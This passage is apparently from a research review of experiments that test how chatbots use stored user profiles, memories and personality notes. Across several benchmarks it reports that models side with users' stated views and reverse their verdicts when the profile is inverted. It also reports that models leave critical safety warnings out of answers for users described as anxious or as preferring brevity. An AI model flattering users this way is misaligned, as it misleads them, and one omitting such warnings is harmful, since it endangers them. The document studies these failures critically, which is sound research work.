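The method needs a reference reply because a likelihood can only be computed for a specific text. Headlines provide one, but nobody knows the right reply to Ruth. A financial adviser could write one that recommends a weekend project. Her profile might then lead the model to suggest a month of unpaid leave, making the adviser's text less probable. The method would count that as a loss, even though the leave could suit her just as well.

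### Choosing what to measure

Counting a feature such as the trial period gives a result that anyone can understand. The researcher should define the feature before looking at the replies, including whether a sabbatical counts, and hide from whoever does the counting which condition each reply came from. But a count misses changes in features that nobody thought to include. For example, Ruth's profile might not affect how often trial periods appear but still cut the number of figures in a typical reply from six to one, which she would probably notice more.

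Embedding similarity can pick up changes that nobody foresaw. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researcher compares replies between the two conditions, and also within each condition to see how much they differ by chance. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu lacked the second comparison for most of their questions about politics, so their similarity scores were hard to interpret. Even with both comparisons, the measure shows only that the replies changed, not whether they suit the user better. It may also be affected more by a warm opening sentence than by the "don't" in "don't resign yet".

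Likelihood is more sensitive than either. The researcher can calculate it directly from the model's probabilities and doesn't need to average out chance variation between replies, although the choice of questions and users still affects the result. The calculation requires access to those probabilities, which ordinary chatbot apps don't show. It also measures the likelihood of a text that somebody else supplied, so a profile can make that text more likely without changing what the model would usually write.

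Judge scores come closest to measuring whether a reply suits the user. A judge model receives the reply with a set of instructions, then scores or categorizes it. Asking the judge what caused a single reply is a mistake, because neither a model nor a person can tell from the transcript alone. Wang and colleagues had a judge rate whether a model's excessive agreement could be attributed to the user's profile. Its average rating for GPT-5.4-mini was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it almost never attributed the agreement to the profile. Yet adding the profile lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score for resisting such agreement from 99.5 to 64.6 out of 100.

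It is safer to have the judge rate how well each reply suits Ruth, without telling it how the reply was produced, and then compare the average ratings between conditions. The judge needs to see Ruth's profile with every reply, including those the model wrote with Paul's profile or with none. Otherwise, it would rate the replies written with Paul's profile for how well they suit Paul. Some replies will reveal their condition by opening with a phrase like "since you support a parent", and a judge may reward that phrase even when the plan that follows is generic. The researcher can check for this by deleting such phrases and having the judge rate the replies again.

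## What removing or swapping stored preferences has shown

In most removal tests, a profile changes a chatbot's replies a great deal. Much of the change doesn't help the user, and some of it is less specific to that user than it seems.

### Thirteen models with and without a profile

The broadest of these experiments is PRISK, which Wang and colleagues ran on 13 models. Each of its 3,000 hand-checked cases combines a profile, some old conversations and a question. The profile lists attributes such as age, job, health and a stated preference. The old conversations touch on the subject of the question but don't help to answer it. For example, a user who asks about the causes of the French Revolution has already told the chatbot that she enjoyed the food in Paris.

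The researchers tested every model with and without the profile and the old conversations, and scored the replies from 0 to 100 on three measures. To measure irrelevant personalisation, they had a judge model rate whether a reply included personal details that the question didn't call for. To measure preference narrowing, they asked 100 open questions, such as how to earn extra income, on behalf of 50 people. They pooled the suggestions from all replies, had a model mark the ones that would be useful to each person, and counted how many of those a reply included.

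The last measure was sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. Some of these cases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the researchers chose posts where readers had decided that the poster had. In others, the user asked for a verdict on a thinker or school of thought, and the user's profile stated a strong opinion about it.

These are the averages for the 13 models. Higher scores are better.

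| What the model received | Avoids irrelevant details | Includes useful options | Resists siding with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user information | 99.9 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| Profile | 50.9 | 43.5 | 30.9 |
| Retrieved conversations | 95.4 | 55.0 | 67.3 |
| Both | 54.0 | 39.6 | 25.3 |

The declines of 46, 42 and 62 points given earlier are the differences between the top and bottom rows. The profile accounts for most of them, and adding old conversations to it makes little difference. These results may understate the effect of the old conversations, because when the model had no profile, the software first used the question alone to determine whether to retrieve anything, and a request to define a financial term seldom requires a search of old chats.

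The near-perfect score at the top of the first column is automatic, since a model can't mention profile details it wasn't given. The drop from that score shows how often models brought up the profile when it wasn't needed. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a retired police officer that economists use GDP much as the police use crime statistics. It correctly told a student what a balance sheet shows, then added a note about her lost sleep, her new baby and her college's counselling service.

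The second column is harder to interpret. It counts only options that would have been useful to that person, so the decline can't be explained solely by the model dropping bad ideas. But a short list can be better than a long one. If a chatbot offered Ruth three suggestions instead of twelve because she prefers small steps, PRISK would count that as a loss. The omissions also varied with traits such as age and gender, which the next section covers.

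People who rated the replies hardly noticed any of this. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average usefulness rating for replies to the narrowing questions fell only from 4.6 to 4.3 when models had both the profile and conversations. In the irrelevance cases, it rose from 3.1 to 3.6. The personal touches may have been harmless or welcome. Raters also can't easily notice that a reply left out an option they never saw, so ratings of single replies are a poor way to detect narrowing.

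Comparisons between individual models are less reliable than the averages. In the paper's main results, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 79.1 for avoiding irrelevant details and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6 when given both the profile and the conversations. In its later check on the number of retrieved passages, they scored 20.0 and 51.0 respectively under what appears to be the same condition, reversing their order.

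The sycophancy scores also need some caution, because Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 55.1 with no profile. A model can't lean towards an opinion that nobody has told it, so something else must have lowered the score, such as a judge that mistakes an ordinary opinion for flattery. Still, the same model's score fell to 0.9 with a profile. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) found a similar effect when it tested AI agents with several memory systems. The average rate of sycophantic failures rose from 19.3 per cent without memory to between about 37.5 and 44.9 per cent with it. Memories also made the agents more likely to choose the wrong settings when they operated other software.

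### Siding with whoever asks

Wang and colleagues used the attribution test described earlier to examine whether a model flatters particular users or would flatter anyone. They classed 57.8 per cent of their 1,000 questions as generic and only 5.5 per cent as profile-specific, with the rest in between. Yet nearly all replies changed sides when the researchers inverted the stated preference.

A model that always agrees with the user's profile would get the highest possible score on both tests. Suppose 20 users ask for an assessment of Hegel, and ten of their profiles say they admire him while the other ten say they find him deliberately obscure. The model will write ten admiring replies and ten dismissive ones. All 20 are sycophantic because each matches the view of the user who asked, so the question counts as generic. Reversing the opinion in any user's profile would also reverse the reply.

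Now suppose the model ignores profiles and is always rude about Hegel. Its replies match the views of only the ten users who dislike him, so a judge that looks for agreement would find sycophancy in half the cases. The question would fall into the middle category, although the profile had no effect. The attribution test counts how many profiles lead to the fault, and the inversion test checks what the reply says. By the definition of dependence used here, the replies that flipped depended on the profile, but the 5.5 per cent does not estimate how often that happens.

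The forum disputes could be different, because a model that excuses everybody would count as generic there and really would be ignoring the profile. If the 1,000 questions included such disputes, the 57.8 per cent mixes two kinds of behaviour. The 5.5 per cent is probably also too low for questions in general. A question that gets a sycophantic reply for one profile in 20 is much less likely to end up in a sample of such replies than one that gets them for every profile.

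For Ruth, the inversion result is the more worrying one. If her profile said that freelancing was overrated and Paul's said the opposite, the chatbot might tell her about the drawbacks and him about the freedom. Both replies would depend heavily on the profile, but neither would tell the user anything they didn't already believe.

### Whose history helps

PRISK mostly uses questions that a model can answer without knowing the user. When a task requires personal information, swapping profiles shows whether the model needs this particular user's history or only some user's history on the relevant subject.

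Wu and colleagues compared users' own records with other people's on six tasks, such as tagging films and writing headlines the way a particular person would. Other people's similar records improved results on two tasks and worsened them on the other four. The user's own records did better on most tasks, even when the researchers picked them at random. Choosing similar records helped consistently only when they were the user's own.

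The researchers then altered the records. Each one paired something the user had been given, such as an article, with what the user had written or approved, such as its headline. Attaching the headlines to the wrong articles did little harm. In some tasks the articles could be removed entirely, which left room for more headlines, and the film-tagging score rose from 0.571 to 0.626. Product ratings were the exception, because a "4" is meaningless without its review. The model apparently used the records as samples of the user's habits rather than as a source of facts about the topic. Most of these experiments used Flan-T5-base, a very small model by current standards, and the tasks reward imitating the user. Advice may work differently, since Ruth wants a plan that suits her rather than one she would have written herself.

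The PRIME experiment by Zhang and colleagues used a harder task. On the Reddit forum Change My View, people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their mind. The system had to pick which of ten replies had persuaded a given user. The test used 133 posts by 41 users. The researchers dropped posts where models often found the right reply without any history, so that picking the reply most people would find persuasive wouldn't be enough.

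As described earlier, swapping in the history of a very similar user did the most harm, apparently because the system confidently applied the wrong preferences. The researchers' measure of similarity supports this explanation, because it compared what users had posted, not which replies had persuaded them. Two people who both argue about taxes may be persuaded by quite different arguments.

Performance partly recovered with less similar histories, but the size of the recovery is uncertain because there were so few users, and especially because the worst result comes from one replacement per user while the others are averages over two. The right history also helped only modestly. With Llama 3.1 8B, the full system ranked the persuasive reply first 22.6 per cent of the time, compared with 16.3 per cent for the model alone.

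The result is still useful for designing swap tests. If a stranger's profile has nothing to do with the question, the model may ignore it, and the swap then works as a removal test. A profile from someone with the same interests but different preferences better tests whether the model has responded to the right person.

### Users who do not fit their type

A profile can also change a reply because the model infers from it what kind of person is asking. A chatbot might read that Ruth is anxious about money and supports a parent, class her as cautious, and give her the advice that cautious people usually get. Removing her profile or swapping it for Paul's would change the reply, so both tests would show dependence even though the model had used nothing about her except that category.

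Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FINPERMA*, built a test that can expose this. They invented 276 investors and assigned each to one of four types, such as the "passive preserver" and the "active accumulator". Each investor lives through five to eight events, including real ones such as the 2020 market crash, and talks to an adviser about them. Fixed rules limit how an event can change the investor's preferences, which the investor reveals indirectly through trades, questions and worries. The test has 2,994 questions, most of them multiple-choice with six options, about what the investor has said, wants or should do.

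Without any history, Qwen3.7-Max got 17.2 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right, close to the 16.7 per cent expected from random guessing, so the wording of the questions gave it almost no help. Some of the other six models reached 26 per cent, so a few answers may have been easier to guess. With the full history, the seven models scored between 31 and 39 per cent.

A low score without history doesn't rule out stereotyping, because the model has no information about the investors' types until it is given the conversations. It can then infer a type from a few remarks and guess the rest. To check for this, *FINPERMA* compares scores for investors who behave as their type suggests with scores for investors who don't. All seven models scored lower on the atypical investors, by 4.5 to 11.2 points.

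Atypical users make a stricter test, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model answers 30 per cent of questions by using what the investor actually said, guesses another 10 per cent from the investor's type, and gets the rest wrong. The guesses are right for typical investors, so the model scores 40 per cent, but wrong for atypical ones, so it scores 30. Only the score on atypical investors measures what the model learned about the individual. A test with only typical users would also give credit for stereotypes, and would give more credit the more typical the users were.

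The researchers conclude that models fall back on stereotypes when a person's own words conflict with a familiar type. That is plausible, but atypical histories also contain more mixed signals, so any reader could find them harder to interpret. To separate these explanations, one could change an investor's age, job and personality to suggest a different type while keeping the stated preferences the same. A model that used the preferences would give the same answers. The investors are synthetic, and real people may depart from type in ways that the rules don't produce.

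The way a system stores the user's history may make stereotyping more likely. On questions about facts, Qwen3.7-Max scored about 27 per cent both with the full conversations and with a memory system called MemOS. On questions that required it to follow the investor's preferences, it scored 52.9 per cent with the full conversations and 31.9 per cent with MemOS. If a system keeps the facts about a user but loses the preferences, the model has little except the user's type on which to base its replies.

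The same check is easy to run on a single chatbot. Paul has a year's savings and no dependents, and he likes numbers, so a model might assume he enjoys taking risks. A tester can add a line to his profile saying he hates financial risk. If the chatbot still urges him to resign at once, it probably relied on a stereotype of people like Paul and didn't use the added line.

### Using a profile where it does not belong

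PRISK's comments about balance sheets are examples of over-personalisation, which means using profile information where it is irrelevant or makes the reply worse. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) gives a more serious example, in which a hotel recommendation mentions the user's past interest in facial cosmetic surgery.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 1,700 questions based on the long conversations of 20 users. Some questions had nothing to do with the user, as when someone who talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS. Others were bait that resembled the user's interests but wasn't about them. For example, Ruth might ask how compound interest works because she is helping a neighbour's child with homework. The benchmark also checked whether models agreed with false claims and whether they gave much the same reply to different questions.

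The researchers paired six models with four memory systems and compared each pair with the same model without memory. Every pair did worse, by between 26.2 and 61.1 per cent. GPT-4o-mini scored 83.1 without memory, 56.0 with plain retrieval and 40.5 with MemU, a more elaborate system. Scores were lower on the bait questions than on the unrelated ones. With plain retrieval, for example, GPT-4o-mini scored 59.0 on the bait questions and 77.6 on the unrelated ones.

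One cause was that the memory systems usually returned something even when nothing in the user's history was relevant. Filtering the results helped, but the methods that reduced over-personalisation most, by up to 20 per cent, often lowered scores on a separate test of remembering the user. *OP-Bench* may also overstate the damage, because repetition makes up a third of the overall score and the benchmark measures it by how similar the replies are. It would penalise a chatbot for giving a vegetarian similar dinner suggestions, even though those suggestions ought to have something in common.

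The layout of the memories matters as well as their content. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) grouped stored memories by area of life instead of putting them in one long list, without changing their content. The best version reduced the use of memories from one area in another by an average of 8.8 per cent across seven models. The result of a removal test might therefore differ if the same profile were stored in another format.

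*OP-Bench* and PRISK mainly look for too much personalisation. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests for both too much and too little. The researchers gave models the profiles of ten invented users and asked for 39 kinds of formal message, such as a loan application or a letter to the tax authorities. Each user had five style preferences, which might include bold type, emojis, a comic tone or a nickname. On average, 1.7 of the five suited the message. Three annotators judged which preferences were suitable, and the researchers kept only the unanimous judgements, so the benchmark leaves out the difficult cases.

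The models still made many mistakes, such as beginning a loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" All ten could list the user's preferences perfectly when asked, so the mistakes didn't come from failing to find them. The last two columns below combine the published rates, weighted by the average number of suitable and unsuitable preferences.

| Model | Used suitable preferences | Used unsuitable preferences | Used any preference | Right decisions |
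|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7% | 86.5% | 87% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.9% | 53.0% | 65% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3% | 41.0% | 57% | 69% |
| A model that ignores all preferences | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66% |

Gemini 3 Pro would rank first on a test that only measured how much the preferences changed the message, because it used nearly all of them whether or not they fitted. But it made the fewest right decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did worse than a model that ignored the preferences, and GPT-5.2 did only slightly better. This scoring treats a missed preference and a misplaced joke as equally bad, but the joke is probably worse in a letter to a bank.

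Much of this was default behaviour. When the researchers told Gemini 3 Pro to use only the preferences that suited the task, its use of unsuitable ones fell from 86.5 to 12.8 per cent, while its use of suitable ones fell by less than four points. GPT-5.2 improved less and still used 21.5 per cent of the unsuitable ones. Newer models have replaced both, so the exact rates are out of date, but the ranking problem would remain with any model.

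### When the right response is to change nothing

When Ruth asks about compound interest for a child's homework, she should get the same explanation as anyone else. A removal test would then find no difference between the replies with and without her profile. It would also find no difference if the system had deleted her profile, if the software had failed to deliver it, or if the model had received it but couldn't interpret it. In every case, p(y | q, h, u) and p(y | q, h) from the earlier formula are equal, so the test can't show whether the model was right to ignore the profile or the memory system failed.

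A model with no memory scores best on benchmarks for over-personalisation, and a model that is bad at using profiles can score well for the same reason. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be why some of the open models they tested avoided irrelevant details better than several commercial ones.

A tester can try the same profile on two questions, one where it should matter and one where it shouldn't. For example, a user's profile should change advice about going freelance but not an explanation of compound interest. Passing both tests shows that the model can use the profile selectively. If the model doesn't adapt the freelance advice, asking it to list the user's stored details will show whether it had the information.

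The homework question needs more replies than one might expect, because a test that finds no difference may have missed a real one. With 40 replies in each condition, as in the earlier example, the true difference could easily be 20 percentage points even if the observed difference is zero. To narrow the margin of error to 5 points for a feature that appears in about half the replies, a researcher would need roughly 770 replies in each condition.

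A model's written reasoning sometimes gives a quicker clue to whether it used the profile. In one example from Yoon and colleagues, a model was drafting a letter to the US immigration service for a user who liked sarcasm, the nickname "Joker" and the format of a school newsletter. In its reasoning, the model listed these preferences and rejected them as inappropriate. This is some evidence that it left them out on purpose, although written reasoning may not fully show how a model reached its answer.

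All these tests also need somebody to decide when a profile should matter. In *BenchPreS*, the three annotators who decided had also written the paper, and in PRISK the researchers made the decision as they wrote the questions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) leaves the decision to users, who compare versions of a reply that use their stored information in different ways, and it trains a scoring model on their choices. One retired police officer might enjoy having GDP explained through crime statistics, while another might wonder why the chatbot mentioned his old job.

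## Experiments with personality, emotion and cognitive traits

A chatbot can usually follow a stored preference directly. If Ruth is vegetarian, her recipes should contain no meat. A trait only describes the user, so the chatbot has to work out how its replies should change. If Ruth is anxious about money details, it could give her fewer figures, explain them more gently, or put the same figures in a better order.

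Experiments show that notes about a user's personality, emotions or cognitive traits can change replies considerably, sometimes by removing information the user needed. It is harder to show that a model responded to the particular trait and not just to the presence of a description.

### Six descriptions and 127 questions

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, derived six psychological types from Chameleon, their collection of Reddit posts. People of one type, for example, are anxious, doubt themselves and want reassurance, while people of another are calm and ambitious and want concrete steps. The researchers turned each type into a written description of personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk. They then put 127 questions to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, once with each description and once with none, which produced 2,667 replies.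 Most of the questions came from opinion surveys, and the rest were everyday dilemmas, such as whether to lend money to relatives who may not pay it back.

The researchers used embeddings to measure how much the replies differed. Adding a description moved replies away from the no-description baseline by 20.6 per cent on average, and the choice of description made little difference. The distance was 20.8 per cent for the anxious type and 19.4 for the ambitious one, and no type exceeded 21.9. A test comparing the variation between the six descriptions with the variation within each one gave F = 2.18 and p = .054. If all six descriptions moved the replies equally far, differences at least this large would turn up 5.4 per cent of the time.

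Harry and colleagues call this shallow persona detection. In their interpretation, the models detected that they had a description but did not adapt to its content. Even this detection is minimal, because a reply can differ from the baseline without naming the trait correctly.

The experiment is weak evidence for this conclusion, partly because the prompt told each model to answer authentically as the person described, not to advise anyone. Given Ruth's description, a model would have answered as Ruth. A model might imitate an anxious person poorly and still be good at helping one.

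The statistical test also leaves out the most important comparison, which is between the replies written for different personality types. Recalculating F from the published averages gives almost exactly 2.18, which confirms that the test compared distances from the baseline. Replies written for the anxious and ambitious types could be equally far from the baseline but quite unlike each other. Even the most similar pair of descriptions produced replies that were 16.7 per cent apart. Nobody knows how much of that difference was chance, because the researchers collected only one reply from each model for each combination of question and description.

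Embeddings can also miss a small but decisive change, such as an added "don't". A p-value of .054 is not good evidence that the descriptions all had the same effect. It is just above the usual threshold of .05, and a somewhat larger set of questions might have put it below.

Some replies did clearly differ. Asked whether military strength is the best way to ensure peace, Llama 3.1 8B expressed worry about the consequences when playing an anxious personality type and dismissed the idea as simplistic when playing a sceptical one. The researchers report that GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 14B gave replies with much the same structure for every type. All three models date from 2024, so they were old when the paper appeared.

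### The same reply, scored in opposite directions

Harry and colleagues also tested three reward models, which score replies so that developers can train a chatbot to give ones people are likely to prefer. The researchers took replies that GPT-4o had written without a description of the user and had each reward model score them with and without one. Adding a description of the anxious type of user raised ArmoRM's scores by 0.76 standard deviations and lowered Skywork's by 1.12, although the replies were identical. A chatbot trained with ArmoRM might therefore learn something different about distressed users from one trained with Skywork.

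However, the reward models differed mainly in whether adding any description at all raised or lowered the score, not in how they treated distress. Skywork's scores fell by 1.02 to 1.12 standard deviations across all six types, while ArmoRM's rose by 0.31 to 0.77. The experiment had no length control, so the extra text itself may have affected the scores.

They also assume that a reply should get the same score whoever the user is. This assumption would be wrong for a score meant to reflect how well a reply suits the user, because generic advice suits some people better than others. Skywork's lower scores might be justified, since GPT-4o wrote the replies without knowing anything about the user.

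### A lasting trait or a bad day

The researchers built Chameleon mainly to separate traits, which last, from states, which describe how someone is at the moment. It contains three posts by each of 1,667 people, all from different Reddit forums. Software extracted emotional and other cues from each post, and GPT-4o used the cues to fill in psychological questionnaires as if it were the author. This gave every post a score on 26 scales. For each scale the researchers calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of variation that comes from lasting differences between people:

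ICC = Var(trait) / (Var(trait) + Var(state) + Var(error))

The share averaged 26 to 28 per cent, depending on the extraction method, and they attribute the other 72 to 74 per cent to people's changing states.

That figure is much less secure than it looks. The remainder includes errors in guessing someone's personality from a single post, and those may be large. The two extraction methods barely agreed on individual scales (average correlation 0.06), although they agreed better on the overall shape of a profile. Harry and colleagues also acknowledge that having only three posts per person inflates their estimate of lasting differences. If they did not correct for this, even random scores would produce an ICC of about 0.25, because the average of three random numbers has a third of the variance of a single one, and (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 1/4. The published values run from 0.25 to 0.31.

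Another of their findings raises the same doubt. When they sorted the posts into the six types, 94.7 per cent of people had posts in at least two, but sorting at random into six equally common types would give 97 per cent.

The scores aren't pure noise, since posts in a forum about suicide scored higher on neuroticism and posts about personal finance scored higher on concern for security. Chameleon also cites earlier psychological research that found more variation within people than between them. The general point may well be right, but the paper doesn't show how large the effect is.

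A chatbot can store a temporary state as if it were a lasting trait. Suppose Ruth writes in March that her bank statement has put her in a panic, and the software saves a note that money makes her anxious. By June she may be calm and want to see every figure. The experiment with 127 questions can't show whether models would handle this well, because its descriptions differed in personality, values and attitudes to risk at once. A direct test would keep Ruth's personality the same and change only how she feels today.

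### Reading a label or watching the user

A chatbot can learn about a user's personality from a stored label or from the user's behavior in the current conversation. Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026), in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, compared the two in 9,000 conversations where a simulated user booked a hotel or a restaurant table. Each user had one of ten traits, such as being extraverted, introverted or disagreeable. The model making the booking was given no information about personality, an instruction to adapt to whatever personality the user showed, or a label and description of the user's trait. The models were GPT-4o, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

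Two judge models rated from 1 to 5 how well the booking model adapted its tone, pace and recommendations. They knew the user's trait but not which information the booking model had received. In separate comparisons, they chose which of two conversations the user would have found more satisfying. The table gives the results for six of the traits and the average for all ten. In the last two columns, the percentages not shown are ties.

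| User's trait | Adaptation, no information | Adaptation, watching the user | Adaptation, trait label | Watching preferred to no information | Label preferred to no information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraverted | 2.02 | 3.46 | 4.74 | 60% to 36% | 73% to 26% |
| Open to experience | 1.84 | 2.77 | 4.20 | 59% to 39% | 82% to 17% |
| Neurotic | 2.65 | 3.82 | 4.17 | 68% to 31% | 64% to 35% |
| Disagreeable | 1.29 | 1.81 | 3.17 | 55% to 44% | 32% to 68% |
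| Introverted | 2.18 | 2.27 | 2.53 | 62% to 30% | 38% to 55% |
| Emotionally stable | 2.71 | 2.71 | 2.76 | 59% to 31% | 52% to 39% |
| All ten traits | 2.22 | 2.70 | 3.40 | 60% to 35% | 57% to 39% |

Giving the model the label produced the most adaptation, but in direct comparisons the judges preferred having it watch the user, by 52 per cent to 43. Disagreeable users account for part of this. With the label, Qwen3 and Gemini tended to answer hostility with hostility, while GPT-4o mostly didn't. Matching a user's hostility counts as adaptation, though few users would welcome it. Across the three models, the adaptation score for disagreeable users more than doubled, but the judges thought these users would have been happier with a model that knew nothing about them.

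Introverted users wrote about seven words per message, while most of the other types averaged between 12 and 37, and the judges identified their introversion no more often than chance. Even with the label, the adaptation score hardly rose. Judges may also find it hard to recognise good adaptation to an introvert, since the best adaptation might be to stay brief and not chat. A simulated user who doesn't show a trait is a poor test of whether a model responds to it. For this reason, *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026), a study of how models advise synthetic help-seekers, first checked whether a separate model could recover each help-seeker's profile from the conversation.

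The results for introverted and emotionally stable users also suggest that some of the improvement had little to do with personality. The judges preferred, by about two to one, the conversations where the model watched these users, although the adaptation scores barely changed. Perhaps the instruction to adapt made the model more attentive to everyone. The label may have had a similar general effect. The researchers could have checked this with a swap test, giving the model another user's label.

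Adapting made the replies somewhat less accurate. The judges rated truthfulness from 1 to 5, marking down any specific claim that neither the database nor the conversation supported. The average fell from 4.71 with no information to 4.61 when the model adapted to the user's behavior and 4.54 when it was given the label. For extraverted users, the label lowered the average from 4.52 to 3.93, and it fell about as much for users who were open to experience. A model might, for example, have told an outgoing user that a restaurant drew a lively crowd when the database listed only its price range and type of food.

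All these users were simulated, and each was prompted to express a single trait. Real people are less consistent, so the experiment is better evidence that labels can mislead a model than of how often they would in practice.

### What an anxious user is not told

*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested newer models and changed as little as possible between conditions. In each of 100 scenarios, the chatbot has a few stored facts that create a risk, and the user asks a question that doesn't mention the risk. For example, the memory records that the user has a petrol generator and an attached garage, and the user asks where to put the generator to keep it out of the rain. Each scenario lists two or three critical items the answer should include. In this one, the answer should tell the user never to run the generator in the garage and to keep it away from doors and windows, because it produces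 carbon monoxide.

One set of stored notes, very like Ruth's profile, says that the user gets anxious and overwhelmed by detailed health or money information, is "not good with numbers" and finds official paperwork stressful. Cahyono compared these notes with three irrelevant lines of similar length. A separate comparison added one line, "Prefers short, simple answers", to a memory that otherwise held only the scenario's facts. The table gives the percentage of answers that left out at least one critical item. An item counted as missing only if two judge models agreed, and each percentage comes from 200 answers.

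| Model | Irrelevant lines | Anxious, not good with numbers | Rise | Facts only | Prefers short answers | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28% | 38% | 10 points | 16% | 64% | 47 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6% | 18% | 12 points | 7% | 23% | 15 points |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 14% | 19% | 6 points* | 9% | 27% | 17 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5% | 12% | 7 points | 4% | 14% | 10 points |
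| GPT-6 Luna | 7% | 10% | 3 points* | 4% | 12% | 7 points |

The rises come from unrounded figures, and those with an asterisk could be due to chance.

The notes about anxiety made three of the five models clearly more likely to leave out something critical, even though the notes contained no requests. The irrelevant lines were a necessary control. On their own they raised Gemini's rate of such omissions from 16 to 28 per cent, so a comparison with the facts alone would have attributed 22 percentage points to the user's anxiety instead of 10.

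The preference for short answers had a larger effect than the trait in every model, and most of all in Gemini. A short answer can include the warning. With the same preference in memory, Gemini once answered the generator question in 23 words and still told the user to keep the generator at least 20 feet from the house, the garage and any windows or doors.

Most of the omissions happened because notes about anxiety, brevity or both made the answers shorter. Answers written with these notes missed a critical item 14 percentage points more often than other answers, but only 3 points more often than other answers of the same length.

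DeepSeek's written reasoning gives more direct evidence that the trait mattered. With the notes about anxiety in memory, 78 per cent of its reasoning texts included a plan to leave out information because of the user, compared with 1 per cent when it had only the facts. In one case, the user was about to complete the purchase of a house near a river. The reasoning included "Avoid numbers, just types", and the answer did not mention that flood cover usually starts only after 30 days. By the definitions used here, this answer shows dependence without integration, because the trait changed the substance of the advice but not in a way that suited someone who needed to be insured by the day of the purchase.

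The anxiety notes rarely led models to choose for the user. Twenty of the scenarios concerned decisions that depend on the user's priorities, such as which kind of life insurance to buy. With the preference for short answers, Gemini picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 38 per cent of its answers and DeepSeek in 33 per cent. No model did so in more than 10 per cent of its answers with the anxiety notes.

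A model can also infer a trait from a passing remark. In Cahyono's experiment, simulated users asked for help with something like organising a garage and mentioned that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms. The models then wrote their own notes for later use and recorded the remark in 78 to 100 per cent of cases. GPT-6 Luna turned it into a general description of the user, writing "The user gets anxious easily and finds numbers and forms difficult".

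Answers to later, unrelated questions missed critical items 3 to 14 points more often than answers based on the facts alone. Much of that increase came from having any earlier chat. When Cahyono used the same chats without the remark as the baseline, the increase was clear only for DeepSeek, at 8 points.

Traits also seem to lose their effect more easily than preferences when the stored profile is long. Cahyono placed the notes among 18 ordinary entries. The preference for short answers kept at least 70 per cent of its effect in four of the five models and about half in Gemini. The notes about anxiety no longer had a clear effect on Gemini or DeepSeek, but still did on GLM. A test with a short profile may therefore exaggerate how much a trait affects replies to someone who has used a chatbot for years.

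The missing information may not always lead to worse decisions. In one test, GPT-6 Luna played the user and made a plan from each answer. With the short-answer preference in memory, 22 per cent of its plans were harmful or uninformed, compared with 20 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. But a capable model can fill gaps from its own knowledge, and a person who has just bought their first generator may not be able to. Specialists also need to check the lists of critical items, because language models wrote and vetted them and Cahyono was the only human reviewer.

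### Which attributes make a difference

*CASTLE* (Jia, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses invented student profiles with 14 attributes each, including age, gender, personality, mood and whether the student had recently passed or failed something. The students ask questions such as how to improve their test scores quickly. A judge model rates each reply from 1 to 5 for empathy, attention to psychological risks, and fit with the student's profile.

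Jia and colleagues tested QwQ-32B on 500 cases, giving it no profile, the full profile, or one attribute at a time. In Chinese, the average score was 2.18 with no profile and 4.24 with the full profile. The most useful single attribute was the student's recent success or failure, which raised the score to 3.90. Mood raised it to 3.75 and gender to only 2.69. In English, the attributes that helped most were the student's tendency to negative emotions and current mood. The researchers conclude that emotional and educational attributes contribute the most. However, the scoring favours emotional attributes, because two of the three ratings concern psychological risk and empathy.

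Adding only the student's gender raised the Chinese empathy rating from 2.21 to 3.92, three-quarters of the gain from the full profile, even though gender doesn't indicate whether a student is upset. Meanwhile, the rating for how well the reply fitted the student fell from 1.90 to 1.72. Presumably QwQ-32B wrote more warmly once it had a profile of any kind, so most of the gain in empathy probably didn't depend on what the profile said.

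This makes the empty profile a poor baseline. The gender-only replies are a stricter one. Compared with them, recent success or failure still adds 1.2 points to the average score and mood adds 1.1, so the emotional attributes seem to matter in themselves. The gains from single attributes also overlap heavily. They add up to about nine times the gain from the full profile, so no single gain can be read as that attribute's share of the total.

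### Why traits are harder to test than preferences

When a profile states a preference, the tester can usually say in advance how the reply should change. For example, the tester can count the words in an answer for a user who likes short ones, or look for meat in a vegetarian's recipes. The tester can't do this for anxiety, because one anxious person feels better with fewer figures and another can't relax until she has seen all of them. Anxiety also has no single opposite, which makes an inversion test hard to design.

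Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as adapting before they can measure it. Harry and colleagues counted any change in meaning, whether it made the reply better or worse. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues asked judges whether the model's manner fitted the user's trait, and hostile replies to hostile users earned higher marks. In *CASTLE*, replies with a warmer tone scored well for empathy even when the model knew only the student's gender.

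Cahyono avoided much of this difficulty by measuring what should stay the same for both kinds of user. Calm and anxious users both need the carbon monoxide warning, so nobody has to decide how an anxious person likes to receive it. However, an answer can pass this test without helping with the anxiety. A 333-word answer that opened with a warning about deadly fumes did well on critical items but might have alarmed a nervous user.

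Cahyono used the same idea to improve the answers. Models first listed what the user must know, without seeing the notes about her personality, and then wrote a simple answer that included those points. When the user was anxious, liked short answers and had just asked for simplicity, this cut DeepSeek's rate of missing critical items from 47 to 19 per cent. The trait could then affect how the model explained the risk, but was less likely to make the model leave it out.

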